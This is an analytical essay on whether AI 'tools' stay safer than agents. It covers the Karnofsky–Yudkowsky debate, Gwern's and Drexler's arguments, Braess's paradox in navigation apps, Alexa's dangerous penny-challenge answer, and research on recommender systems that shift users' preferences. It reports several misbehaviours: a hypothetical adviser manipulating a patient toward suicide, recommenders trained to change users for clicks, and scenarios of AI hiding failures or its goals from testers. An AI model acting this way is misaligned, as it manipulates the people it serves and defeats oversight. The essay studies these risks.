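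The full explanation for one of Deep Blue's pawn moves is a tree of billions of positions. If a system predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. A system could never finish listing every effect of a plan, so any usable explanation has to leave most of them out, and choosing which to omit requires knowledge of what people care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which would destroy her music collection. A system that has no information that music is valuable may not mention this difference.

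If the system must give explanations that people understand, it has to model its user, and what it says can become a way of influencing that user. Yudkowsky simplified a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain and near because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

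This example doesn't quite refute Karnofsky, who had specified a fixed display routine. The system in the example selects its words for their effect on the patient, so it is an agent whose actions are statements. But a fixed routine works for a road map because everyone already knows how to read one. Developers who want clear explanations of complicated plans will be tempted to reward whatever explanations users respond to, which would produce something closer to Yudkowsky's system. A chatbot that writes its own explanations after training on people's ratings of its answers is already some way in that direction.

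The protein example seems weaker, because a laboratory could make the protein and test it. People can often check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Plans that can't be tried out first are harder to check. One of Karnofsky's readers wrote a mock program that computes the best action for achieving peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later in the story, the world is quiet, apparently because no people are left.

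Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's factual claims about software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and apply stability control, and factory robots move, all without a person's approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software that shows people information is easier to notice, but most other software acts on its own because waiting for a person takes too long or adds too little.

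Yudkowsky was right about this, and it undermines Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. It is much weaker evidence that agents are dangerous. Engine controllers have acted without being asked in enormous numbers of cars, and Yudkowsky did not suggest that they had caused trouble. Of his examples, only trading is linked to an obvious disaster, the Flash Crash, and he did not mention it. Both men used deployed software as evidence of what developers would choose to build, and neither compared the accident records of programs that advise with those of programs that act.

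Yudkowsky answered the charge of neglect by arguing that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or Vernor Vinge, or in the leading AI textbook, either. He added that many people had each proposed a different obvious solution, and the institute could not discuss them all. A reader objected that two prominent researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did think tool AI was the most likely approach.

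The two men continued the argument in the comments, where Karnofsky conceded that computers may model the world in ways people can't recognize. He would not have understood a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but he could see from the route display what the program predicted and roughly why. Developers had repeatedly solved this kind of problem by building something, inspecting its output and adjusting it. He asked why that should stop working for general AI, and why anyone should instead try to prove a system safe before running it.

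Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was not comparable to a human brain. He argued that even the program that had won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms, would be much harder to interpret than a route, and that programmers would not arrive at AI by generalizing a map program until it could plan everything. He also objected to arguing by such comparisons, which he called "reference class tennis". Ray Kurzweil compares AI to other technologies that improve exponentially, Robin Hanson compares it to the farming and industrial revolutions, and each is sure his own comparison is right. Yudkowsky preferred to analyze what a particular design would do.

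Karnofsky asked for examples of existing software where building and inspecting had failed and proof in advance had been necessary. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software. Another complained that ruling out all evidence from similar cases is itself a way to win at reference class tennis. That seems fair, especially since Yudkowsky had just used engine controllers and trading programs as a reference class. But Yudkowsky's preferred method shows which similarities matter. Google Maps is safe to consult because its search doesn't include its user, so it is good evidence only about systems that share that property, however capable they are.

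### Whether tools would stay tools

Even if safe tools are possible, people may prefer agents. Karnofsky had considered one version of this worry, in which a group races to build an agent to gain power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016 and expanded since, describes a more ordinary pressure that does not depend on bad actors.

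The argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person's review takes up a fraction h of the total time, then improving everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a program takes one second to reach a decision and a person takes one second to approve it, h is a half, and even an instantaneous program would only double the speed. If the program takes only a hundredth of a second, removing the person would make the process 101 times faster. So as the program gets faster, its owner gains more by removing the person.

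Gwern traces the shrinking role of humans in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. People still helped by preparing openings, but during the game they had become a liability. Gwern expects the same elsewhere, because people would rather arrive without having to drive than get good directions from Google Maps.

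Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human experts' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. This counts against Karnofsky's claim to Tallinn in 2011 that most useful superhuman programs were closer to "written by humans" than to programs that taught themselves from the rules and a goal.

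However, AlphaGo learned on a simulated board, and once trained it could recommend moves instead of playing them. Its history suggests that developers will let systems act during training, but not that the finished product has to act in the world. The economic argument therefore seems the more important of the two. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to systems that act, though the economic pressure would remain.

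Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected the pressure to be strong in some places and weak in others. In missile defense or high-frequency trading, deciding slowly often means losing, so he expected AI to take control. Strategy leaves more time to decide. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for an immediate response to an attack, but people have planned and revised it over decades. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders who want to stay in charge can choose among them. In terms of Gwern's calculation, removing the person would still save a lot of time, but that time would be worth much less.

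Drexler also thought that a service could have broad knowledge without becoming an agent. A translation system would do better if it knew history, psychology and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Optimizing it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on translating, because any other computation would be wasted.

His most useful contribution to this dispute concerns advice. Suppose that following a plan would be worth V to the user and ignoring it worth nothing. A developer could train an adviser to maximize either of two scores:

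- results: P(user follows the plan) × V
- results if followed: V

Suppose V is 10, and an honest description persuades 30% of users to follow the plan while an exaggerated one persuades 90%. The first score gives the honest description 3 and the exaggerated one 9. The second gives both 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. A route planner already uses the second kind of score, because it ranks routes by how long they would take if somebody drove them. Drexler's proposal therefore partly answers Tallinn by suggesting how a system that does model people might keep the property that makes Google Maps trustworthy. But the second score doesn't reward honesty either, so something else would have to make the descriptions accurate.

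Drexler did not think this would be enough. If developers compete for users, the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one, just as false news stories can attract the most attention. A company could train every version of its adviser on the safe score and still end up with one that manipulates people, because it kept whichever version sold best.

### How accurate directions can make traffic worse

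All of this concerns advice that might mislead its recipient, but a tool can also do harm when its advice is honest and correct. The standard illustration is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes everyone's journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

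The town then opens a shortcut from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so short that driving it takes no time. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and gets across in 40 minutes, so others follow. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it. That is still less than 45, so every driver has reason to use both narrow roads. When they all do, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to one of the old routes alone needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

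Now suppose that only people with a navigation app know about the shortcut, and that everyone else still splits evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Once more than 2,500 people use the app, even its users are worse off than before the shortcut opened. The app still looks like a success to anyone who compares users with other drivers, because users always do better. Each user also receives the fastest route available.

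Karnofsky's definition of a tool misses this problem because it takes the data as fixed, while a route planner's advice changes the traffic it describes. One of his readers had pointed out that it isn't clear whether such a program should predict what happens if a person takes an action or what happens if the program recommends it. The two are practically the same for a paper map, but they can be very different for an app with thousands of users.

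The obvious fix makes the app less of a tool, because it would have to manage its users instead of simply showing each of them the best option. To minimize the average trip, it should send 500 drivers through the shortcut, which would take them 45 minutes, and leave the other 3,500 on the old routes, which would take 67.5. The average would be about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than with no shortcut. But the app would have to withhold from 3,500 people a route that would be faster for each of them, and somebody would have to decide whose journey matters more.

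It is unclear how often this happens on real roads. Gwern brought Braess's paradox into the debate about advanced AI, warning that drivers become "appendages" of the app. He noted that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles, but the essay gives no measurements of the apps' effect. A resident who sees queues on a once-quiet street is probably right that traffic there has increased. Finding out whether total travel time has gone up would require an estimate of how the same drivers would have fared without the apps, which also steer people around accidents and closed roads. Google Maps was the central example in Karnofsky's objection and Yudkowsky's reply, but neither considered that the app might make traffic worse.

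### Alexa and Siri

Karnofsky had also classed Siri as a tool. Siri didn't quite fit the label, since it could set an alarm or send a message, but it did so only when a user named the action. Voice assistants are a good test of his views because they were in millions of homes and companies have since rebuilt the two best-known ones.

In December 2021 a 10-year-old girl asked Amazon's assistant Alexa for a "challenge to do". Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, according to The Tribune's *Alexa tells girl to touch live plug with penny, Amazon fixes bug*. She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been doing harmless physical challenges from a gym teacher on YouTube. Black Enterprise's *Amazon’s Alexa Suggests Dangerous ‘Penny Challenge’ To 10-Year-Old Girl* reports that Alexa took the suggestion from the web. The challenge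 had spread in 2020 and can cause electric shocks and fires, according to Business Insider's *Amazon says it fixed an error* (2021). Livdahl said her daughter was too smart to do it, and Amazon said it fixed the error as soon as it learned of it.

This is almost exactly the failure Karnofsky had allowed for. The program matched the words of a request, ranked a terrible answer first and reported it, with no intention of hurting anyone. The safeguard was that a person had to act on the answer, and it worked because the child had the good sense not to. Alexa also did not fully meet Karnofsky's definition of a tool, which requires showing the likely effects of the first choice and listing other good options, as Google Maps does when it draws a route that the driver can inspect. A voice assistant usually gives only one answer, so the user has to make the final decision without most of the information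 needed to make it well.

The case is a single incident that became news because Livdahl's tweet went viral, so it is weak evidence of how often such systems give dangerous advice. It does show that a system can give such advice without any tendency to manipulate.

Karnofsky's forecast that general AI would by default be a tool looked fairly good for a while. When Ben West published *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* in April 2023, the most capable general models were chatbots, which mostly answered questions and left any action to people. Products have changed a good deal since then.

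Amazon's new assistant, Alexa+, uses generative AI. By October 2026 it was free for all Amazon Prime members on Echo speakers, tablets, phones and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). A free early version reached Japan on October 29 (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*). Announcing new devices that week, Amazon (2026) said that hundreds of millions of customers were using its new Alexa experiences, and that they were talking to Alexa two to three times more and asking it to do more complex things. The new speakers connect Alexa to lights, locks and thermostats. One has a camera that lets Alexa recognize a box of cereal and help the speaker's owner reorder it.

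Apple took longer than it had expected to rebuild Siri (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). In June 2026 it presented the new version, which has its own app, and described a collaboration with Google on the Gemini models (Hall, 2026, *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features*). The overhaul reached the public in September with iOS 27 (AppleInsider, 2026, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*). In an early review on Engadget, Smith (2026, *iOS 27 preview*) called the new Siri practical but plain.

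Shopping is the clearest sign of the pressure Gwern described. Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed outside shopping agents as "still not great, nor more convenient", and Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. A company has little reason to block a rival's assistant unless it thinks whoever runs the assistant will influence what people buy. This also supports Drexler's warning about competition, because a shop profits when customers take advice from an assistant it supplies.

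Amazon's figures are self-reported and do not show how much people delegate to Alexa, since they may count somebody who asks whether a kettle is dishwasher-safe as a user alongside somebody who lets Alexa do the weekly shopping. If an assistant finds the cereal and the owner confirms the order, a person still performs the last step, as Karnofsky wanted. But approving an order is a small, frequent decision, and it is easy to imagine people turning the confirmation off. His forecast about what companies would build therefore looks less accurate than it did in 2023. Companies' preference for selling agents is not evidence against his separate claim that tools would be safer than agents.

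## Recommenders as the first case of AI with the wrong objective

A recommender resembles one of Karnofsky's tools in that it displays items and leaves the user to choose among them. Unlike a route planner, though, it has to predict what its user will do, and the items it shows can change what that user does next. In 2019, several writers on AI risk argued that companies had already put AI with the wrong objective in front of billions of people.

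### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) contains the boldest version of this view. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, writes that social media algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. He says the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show items the user already likes, because predictable users can be fed items they are likely to click on. He thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. He then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

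Russell uses recommenders as a precedent, so it matters whether his account of them is accurate. He claims that companies set the algorithms to maximize clicks, that the algorithms learned to change people, and that these changes damaged politics. Each claim needs different evidence. He offers none for the last two in this passage, and in its only note he narrows the second considerably. A simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns to predict clicks from past examples, "may not have this effect". It may if a company combines it with A/B testing, trying two versions on different groups of users and keeping the better one. Russell expects the effect from two other kinds of algorithm if they track the user's state or history. Bandit algorithms try different items and move toward those that do well, and reinforcement learning finds, by trial and error, behavior that earns a high total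 reward over time. The main text doesn't mention that his second claim depends on how a platform trains its recommender.

"Predictable" also only loosely describes the users a company profits from. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Clicks come from users who reliably want something the platform has plenty of, which could be football or knitting as easily as partisan news. Russell finds it hard to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably click on. That is a reason to doubt that maximizing clicks favors centrism, but it gives little reason to think that extremism is favored over nonpolitical interests such as football.

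### Recommenders as practice for advanced AI

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, made a more practical case to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money. They argued that the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Twitter optimize easily measured things, such as clicks and time spent, that are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". An aligned recommender would pursue what its users would choose with more information and more time to think. A user might tell it in ordinary words that she wants to get fit, or look at a monthly summary of her viewing and ask for a different mix.

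They estimated the direct benefit from the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which was about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They also guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for advanced AI, and so cut the risk from AI by 0.01–0.1%. Using a borrowed figure of 3 billion healthy years for the annual scale of that risk, they put the indirect benefit at 300,000 to 3 million healthy years, about as large as the direct one. Vendrov admitted to "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

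The reasoning behind the 1–10% figure is that recommenders have to learn complicated human values from feedback of mixed quality, communicate with the people they serve, and withstand manipulation by intelligence agencies and by companies gaming search results. Researchers would also find out quickly whether an idea worked, because so many people use these systems. Working on recommenders would be good practice in finding out what people want, but no practice in dealing with a system that understands it is being tested and hides its goals, which Bostrom thought was the central problem.

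Vendrov and Nixon saw some of this danger. If people came to trust recommenders that had been made to work well, they might hand more decisions to AI, and the methods that had worked on recommenders might then fail on more capable systems. Partial success could also cause trouble, because a recommender that filters out anger might suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

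In October 2021, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend strongly on it. That is true of the argument that working on recommenders is good practice, since practice can be useful even if nobody has been hurt. It is less true of the estimate of a million healthy years, which is based on the assumption that people are worse off than they could be.

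Lê Nguyên Hoang's *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020) went further and called alignment of present-day systems the greatest priority of all, whether or not one worries about advanced AI. Hoang's main example was YouTube, where people watched a billion hours of video a day, 70% of it because of recommendations. He argued that a better algorithm could promote vaccination. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, so preventing a tenth of those deaths through better information would have saved 14,000 lives that year. He also thought the work would attract scientists, engineers and managers who would never join a project about machines that did not exist yet. He reported meeting "a sort of contempt" for short-term work among effective altruists.

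A commenter objected that Hoang had shown the work was plausibly worthwhile, but not that it was better than alternatives such as buying targeted advertisements to promote vaccination. Hoang replied that the effect of recommenders is very hard to quantify, pointed to an experiment Facebook had run on its news feed, and said the lack of good estimates showed how neglected the subject was. The lack of estimates does show neglect, but the effect could also turn out to be small.

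Hoang also meant something different by an aligned recommender. He wanted it to encourage exercise, interest in meat substitutes, donations to effective charities and concern for the distant future. Many people might endorse these aims, but a recommender that promotes them acts to change what its users want, which is what Russell accused existing recommenders of doing. Whether such influence is acceptable has to depend on something besides the change in preferences itself, such as whether users would approve of the change if they understood it.

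### Slow failure through proxies

*What failure looks like* (March 2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe that involves no sudden betrayal. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on people like Bob and keep whichever works, because votes are easy to count. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can easily score the answer. Christiano thought machine learning would widen this gap by making it easy to search through enormous numbers of strategies for reaching measurable goals.

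People would give these systems proxies for what they care about, and the proxies would gradually fail. Companies would increase profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would raise the public's sense of security by hiding their own failures. For a while, people would notice and improve the proxies. Eventually this would become too complicated for them, so they would leave it to systems that also pursued something easy to measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

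*What failure looks like* doesn't mention recommenders, but its readers made the connection. Carl Shulman, a researcher, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He thought the situation in between was unstable. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said that in his median outcome, people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

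Recommenders are much better evidence about this scenario than about Bostrom's. Christiano's slow failure requires only strong optimization of measurable things and people who can't keep up, and both are already visible in the companies that run recommenders. A treacherous turn, by contrast, requires a system that understands its makers. If these companies find better measures as fast as the old ones fail, slow failure looks less likely. The second half of Christiano's post, about systems that seek influence for themselves, is closer to Bostrom's scenario, and a news feed provides hardly any evidence about such systems.

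### When clicks mismeasure what people want

Complaints about recommenders tend to mix three mechanisms. Clicks may be a poor measure of what people want. Ranking items for clicks may change what people want, as a side effect. And if a company trains a system to maximize long-run clicks, the training may favor changing what people want because this leads to more clicks.

This kind of mismeasurement is very common. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) describes a medical model that was supposed to identify people at risk of a stroke but mostly identified people who used a lot of health care, because the data recorded strokes only for people who saw a doctor and got tested. Clicks are a similarly imperfect measure of enjoyment, and it would be natural to blame the companies' need for advertising money.

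*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell which case it is just by watching what people eat.

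In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's preferences count as the real ones. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Each item is worth v on average while the thoughtful self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, these assumptions give

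average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line comes from items the user wants, and the second comes from items the user then consumes on impulse. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so a wanted item gives the user a gain of 1 and an unwanted one gives a loss of 1.

| Feed | Items wanted, on average | Chance an item appeals to impulse | Average session | Average benefit |
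|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50% | 11 items | 9 |
| More compulsive | 10 | 90% | 19 items | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 20 | 50% | 21 items | 19 |

Both changes nearly double the time people spend, but one more than doubles the benefit to users and the other almost eliminates it. A platform that measures only session length would count both as improvements. If the chance rose to 92%, the average benefit would be negative, and a user who foresaw this would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

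The user's tastes don't change, so nobody has manipulated anyone in Russell's sense. The obvious remedy is to ask people what they think. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes how engineers at a short-video platform trained the recommender partly on users' answers to questionnaires. In a seven-day test, both reported satisfaction and watch time rose. This suggests that companies can sometimes improve a proxy without losing money, although a week is too short to show whether people later regret the extra viewing. Reported satisfaction is also a proxy. Christiano's examples of what is easy to measure included raising people's reported life satisfaction, as opposed to helping them live good lives.

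### When the feed changes the user

What people see can also change what they like. Suppose a recommender shows a user one item at each step, either ordinary or partisan. The user initially clicks on 30% of ordinary items and 28% of partisan ones, but each partisan item shown has a 20% chance of permanently raising the user's click rate on partisan items to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the example is enough to show how a side effect differs from an incentive.

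A system that looks one step ahead shows ordinary items, because they have a 30% chance of a click and the alternative has 28%. Over ten steps it gets an expected 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 clicks, and the user's tastes don't change.

Now suppose the system always shows partisan items. By step t, the user has seen t − 1 of them and remains unchanged with probability 0.8^(t−1), so

expected clicks at step t = 0.60 − 0.32 × 0.8^(t−1)

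The partisan policy earns 0.28 clicks at the first step, 0.34 at the second and 0.56 at the tenth. Over ten steps it earns about 4.6 clicks, about 50% more than the ordinary items. By the end, 89% of users have changed. Training on total clicks therefore favors the partisan policy, even though the code contains no reference to politics or persuasion.

Showing a partisan item can increase total clicks even over a short horizon. It loses 0.02 clicks now but has a 20% chance of changing the user in a way that adds 0.30 clicks at each later step. The expected gain is 0.06 clicks per step, so one later step more than makes up for the loss. Even if only one user in a hundred changed, seven later steps would be enough. Long horizons can therefore make very small influences on people worth exploiting, provided that the company has enough data for the training to pick them up.

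If the user initially clicked on partisan items 32% of the time, the one-step system would show them too. The same 89% of users would change after ten steps, but only as a side effect, since the system would make the same choice even if tastes never changed. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the incentive to change people but doesn't guarantee that they stay the same. Russell's description fits the system with the incentive, while much of what people complain about could come from the side effect. The incentive is more interesting for the argument about advanced AI because it resembles instrumental convergence, in that the system changes the user as a means to its goal, although nobody specified that means.

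### Simulated users

Three years after his book, Russell and three other researchers used a simulation to study this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to help a company predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users. This is hard because nobody can observe preferences directly. A company sees only the items it offered and the ones people chose.

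Their method assumes that people are more likely to choose items that better suit their preferences. They trained a neural network on past offers and choices to infer each user's likely preferences at the next step. To test a new recommender, they had it make an offer, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added that choice to the history, and repeated this many times.

They tried it on simulated users because they could check the estimates against the truth only in simulation. They represented a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and an item was more engaging the closer its direction was to the user's. Users gradually adopted whatever tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them, as in Russell's idea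 about predictable users.

The network's estimates of preferences were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how the users worked. Carroll and colleagues then compared recommenders trained to satisfy users immediately with others trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement. The recommender trained on long-run engagement shifted users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The one trained for immediate satisfaction shifted them the same way, but less strongly.

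To discourage this, they added two terms to the score used in training:

score = engagement + a × (engagement under original tastes) + b × (engagement under natural tastes)

The second term measures how well the chosen items would have suited the user's initial tastes. The third measures how well they would have suited the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. This score gives less credit to a system that changes people until they love what it shows them, because they would not have liked it before. For the results in the table, the researchers weighted all three terms equally and used the simulated users' true preferences.

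| Training | Engagement | Under original tastes | Under natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one, but with items its users would not originally have liked. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight. That left engagement lower than the short-sighted recommender achieved without any penalty. A company that had adopted long-horizon training to increase engagement would lose slightly more than it had gained, so it probably wouldn't add the penalty voluntarily.

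A real company would also have to rely on estimated preferences. When the researchers did so, the penalized system still ranked above the manipulative one, but the estimates put the manipulative system's combined score at 8.91 when its true score was 6.33. Overestimating a manipulative system is worrying in a method meant to detect manipulation, even though it did not change the ranking here.

The experiment is limited as evidence about real recommenders. It used a setting chosen so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and the paper acknowledges that not every real setting will be like that. It also says that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The paper, which Russell co-wrote, is much more cautious on this point than his book.

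### Recommenders that look ahead

Whether the incentive exists outside simulations depends partly on how companies train their systems. The clearest early case is Facebook. In *Horizon* (2018), the company's engineers described a platform for reinforcement learning that several of its teams used, with notifications as the main case study. For each possible notification, the system decides whether to send it or drop it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it replaced a supervised system for some notifications, because that system could not capture value arriving long after a notification went out. Activity on the site rose. The new system learned an estimate of this form:

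value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action next time

At γ = 0, the system maximizes only the immediate reward, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight it gives to later rewards. In the example of partisan items, trying to change a user who never leaves would be worthwhile for any γ above 0.25.

*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that the rewards in Facebook's notification system reflected people's activity on the site and the number of notifications sent. This is the kind of proxy Russell worried about, but considering future rewards need not make such a system more manipulative. People who get too many notifications may turn them off, and a system that considers only the immediate reward has no reason to avoid that. The case study also covered only notifications about posts, friends and groups, so it doesn't show that Facebook used reinforcement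 learning to choose political content for the news feed.

Other companies have since used reinforcement learning to choose content. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta, Facebook's owner, as leaders in this work and say it has brought significant gains. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a long-horizon system with a one-step system on 40 million users of a video platform. With the long-horizon system, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. In theory, looking ahead helps only if what a system shows now affects what happens later, so this gain suggests that the items did influence users' later behavior. But the system optimized only a single session, and the influence may have been as innocent as offering enough variety to keep people from getting bored.

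The Chinese company Kuaishou used a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that optimizes the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and the person who makes the videos. The company tested it on more than 20 million users of the live-streaming feed in its Kwai app from July to October 2024, and revenue rose by 38.64%. On its main short-video feed, watch time rose by only 0.131% and weekly retention by only 0.021%. The engineers credit the system with strengthening relationships between viewers and video makers. A stronger attachment to a performer is a change in what a viewer wants, so this comes closer than the other cases to a deployed system that makes money by changing preferences. The stronger attachment could also mean that people found performers they enjoy, which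 would raise revenue too.

Companies can also pursue long-run results without reinforcement learning. Pinterest, where people save pictures and ideas, trained its ranking to predict whether users would return to saved items up to seven days later. The Pinterest paper *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month A/B test with about 12 million people in each group. If a company keeps whichever version does better in such a test, it selects for anything that improves the two-month result, including changes in users that neither version was designed to cause. Engineers can therefore end up choosing a simple click predictor that favors changes in users. Russell mentioned this route in his note, and it resembles Drexler's worry about companies that keep whichever adviser sells best.

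## What experiments show about recommenders and their users

A company could end up selecting for changes in its users, but that does not show that any company has. In April 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff, 2021) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but he was not convinced that existing ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard to him, and he expected any gain from it to be undetectable amid the noise or negligible compared with the gain from showing people what they already like to click on.

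He also wanted to distinguish preferences from information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches all of it may have liked that sort of thing all along. Another reader, Ozzie Gooen, thought the two were hard to separate, and asked whether a disagreement about abortion would be one of preferences or of information.

A reader called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. The content may then make them more extreme, but only as a side effect. SamClarke replied that it hardly matters whether a system "intends" anything if training rewards changing users. Reallyeli then restated the question without referring to intent, asking whether training would still produce a system that shows as much extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable.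 Reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks in the short term too.

That question gives "the system seeks the change" a testable meaning. A recommender seeks to change its users if it would show them something else without the reward that the change brings. It is easier to test whether engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time) is a poor proxy for what users want, and whether ranking changes users' attitudes at all.

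In the same year, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the most widely read arguments against recommenders and came away unsure whether there was a major problem. Vendrov and Nixon credited a comment of his when they conceded that their evidence of harm was weak. Shah thought that a plausible story about billions of people is worth very little without data. He was unimpressed, for example, by a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies. The host had pointed out that bad things also happen on WhatsApp, which has no recommender, and this suggests that recommenders may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and seemed to treat this as support for his own case.

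Shah added that people who don't know what is wrong can't tell whether a change will help. If users could ask a recommender in plain words for what they want, many might ask for proof that the other side is awful. He also doubted that researchers would learn much about advanced AI from recommenders, because these systems don't make plans in new situations. Vendrov answered that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out new sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems merely repeat what has worked before.

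### Whether engagement measures what users want

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

Of the political tweets selected by the ranking, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much answers typically vary) higher overall, and rated the political ones 0.18 SD lower.

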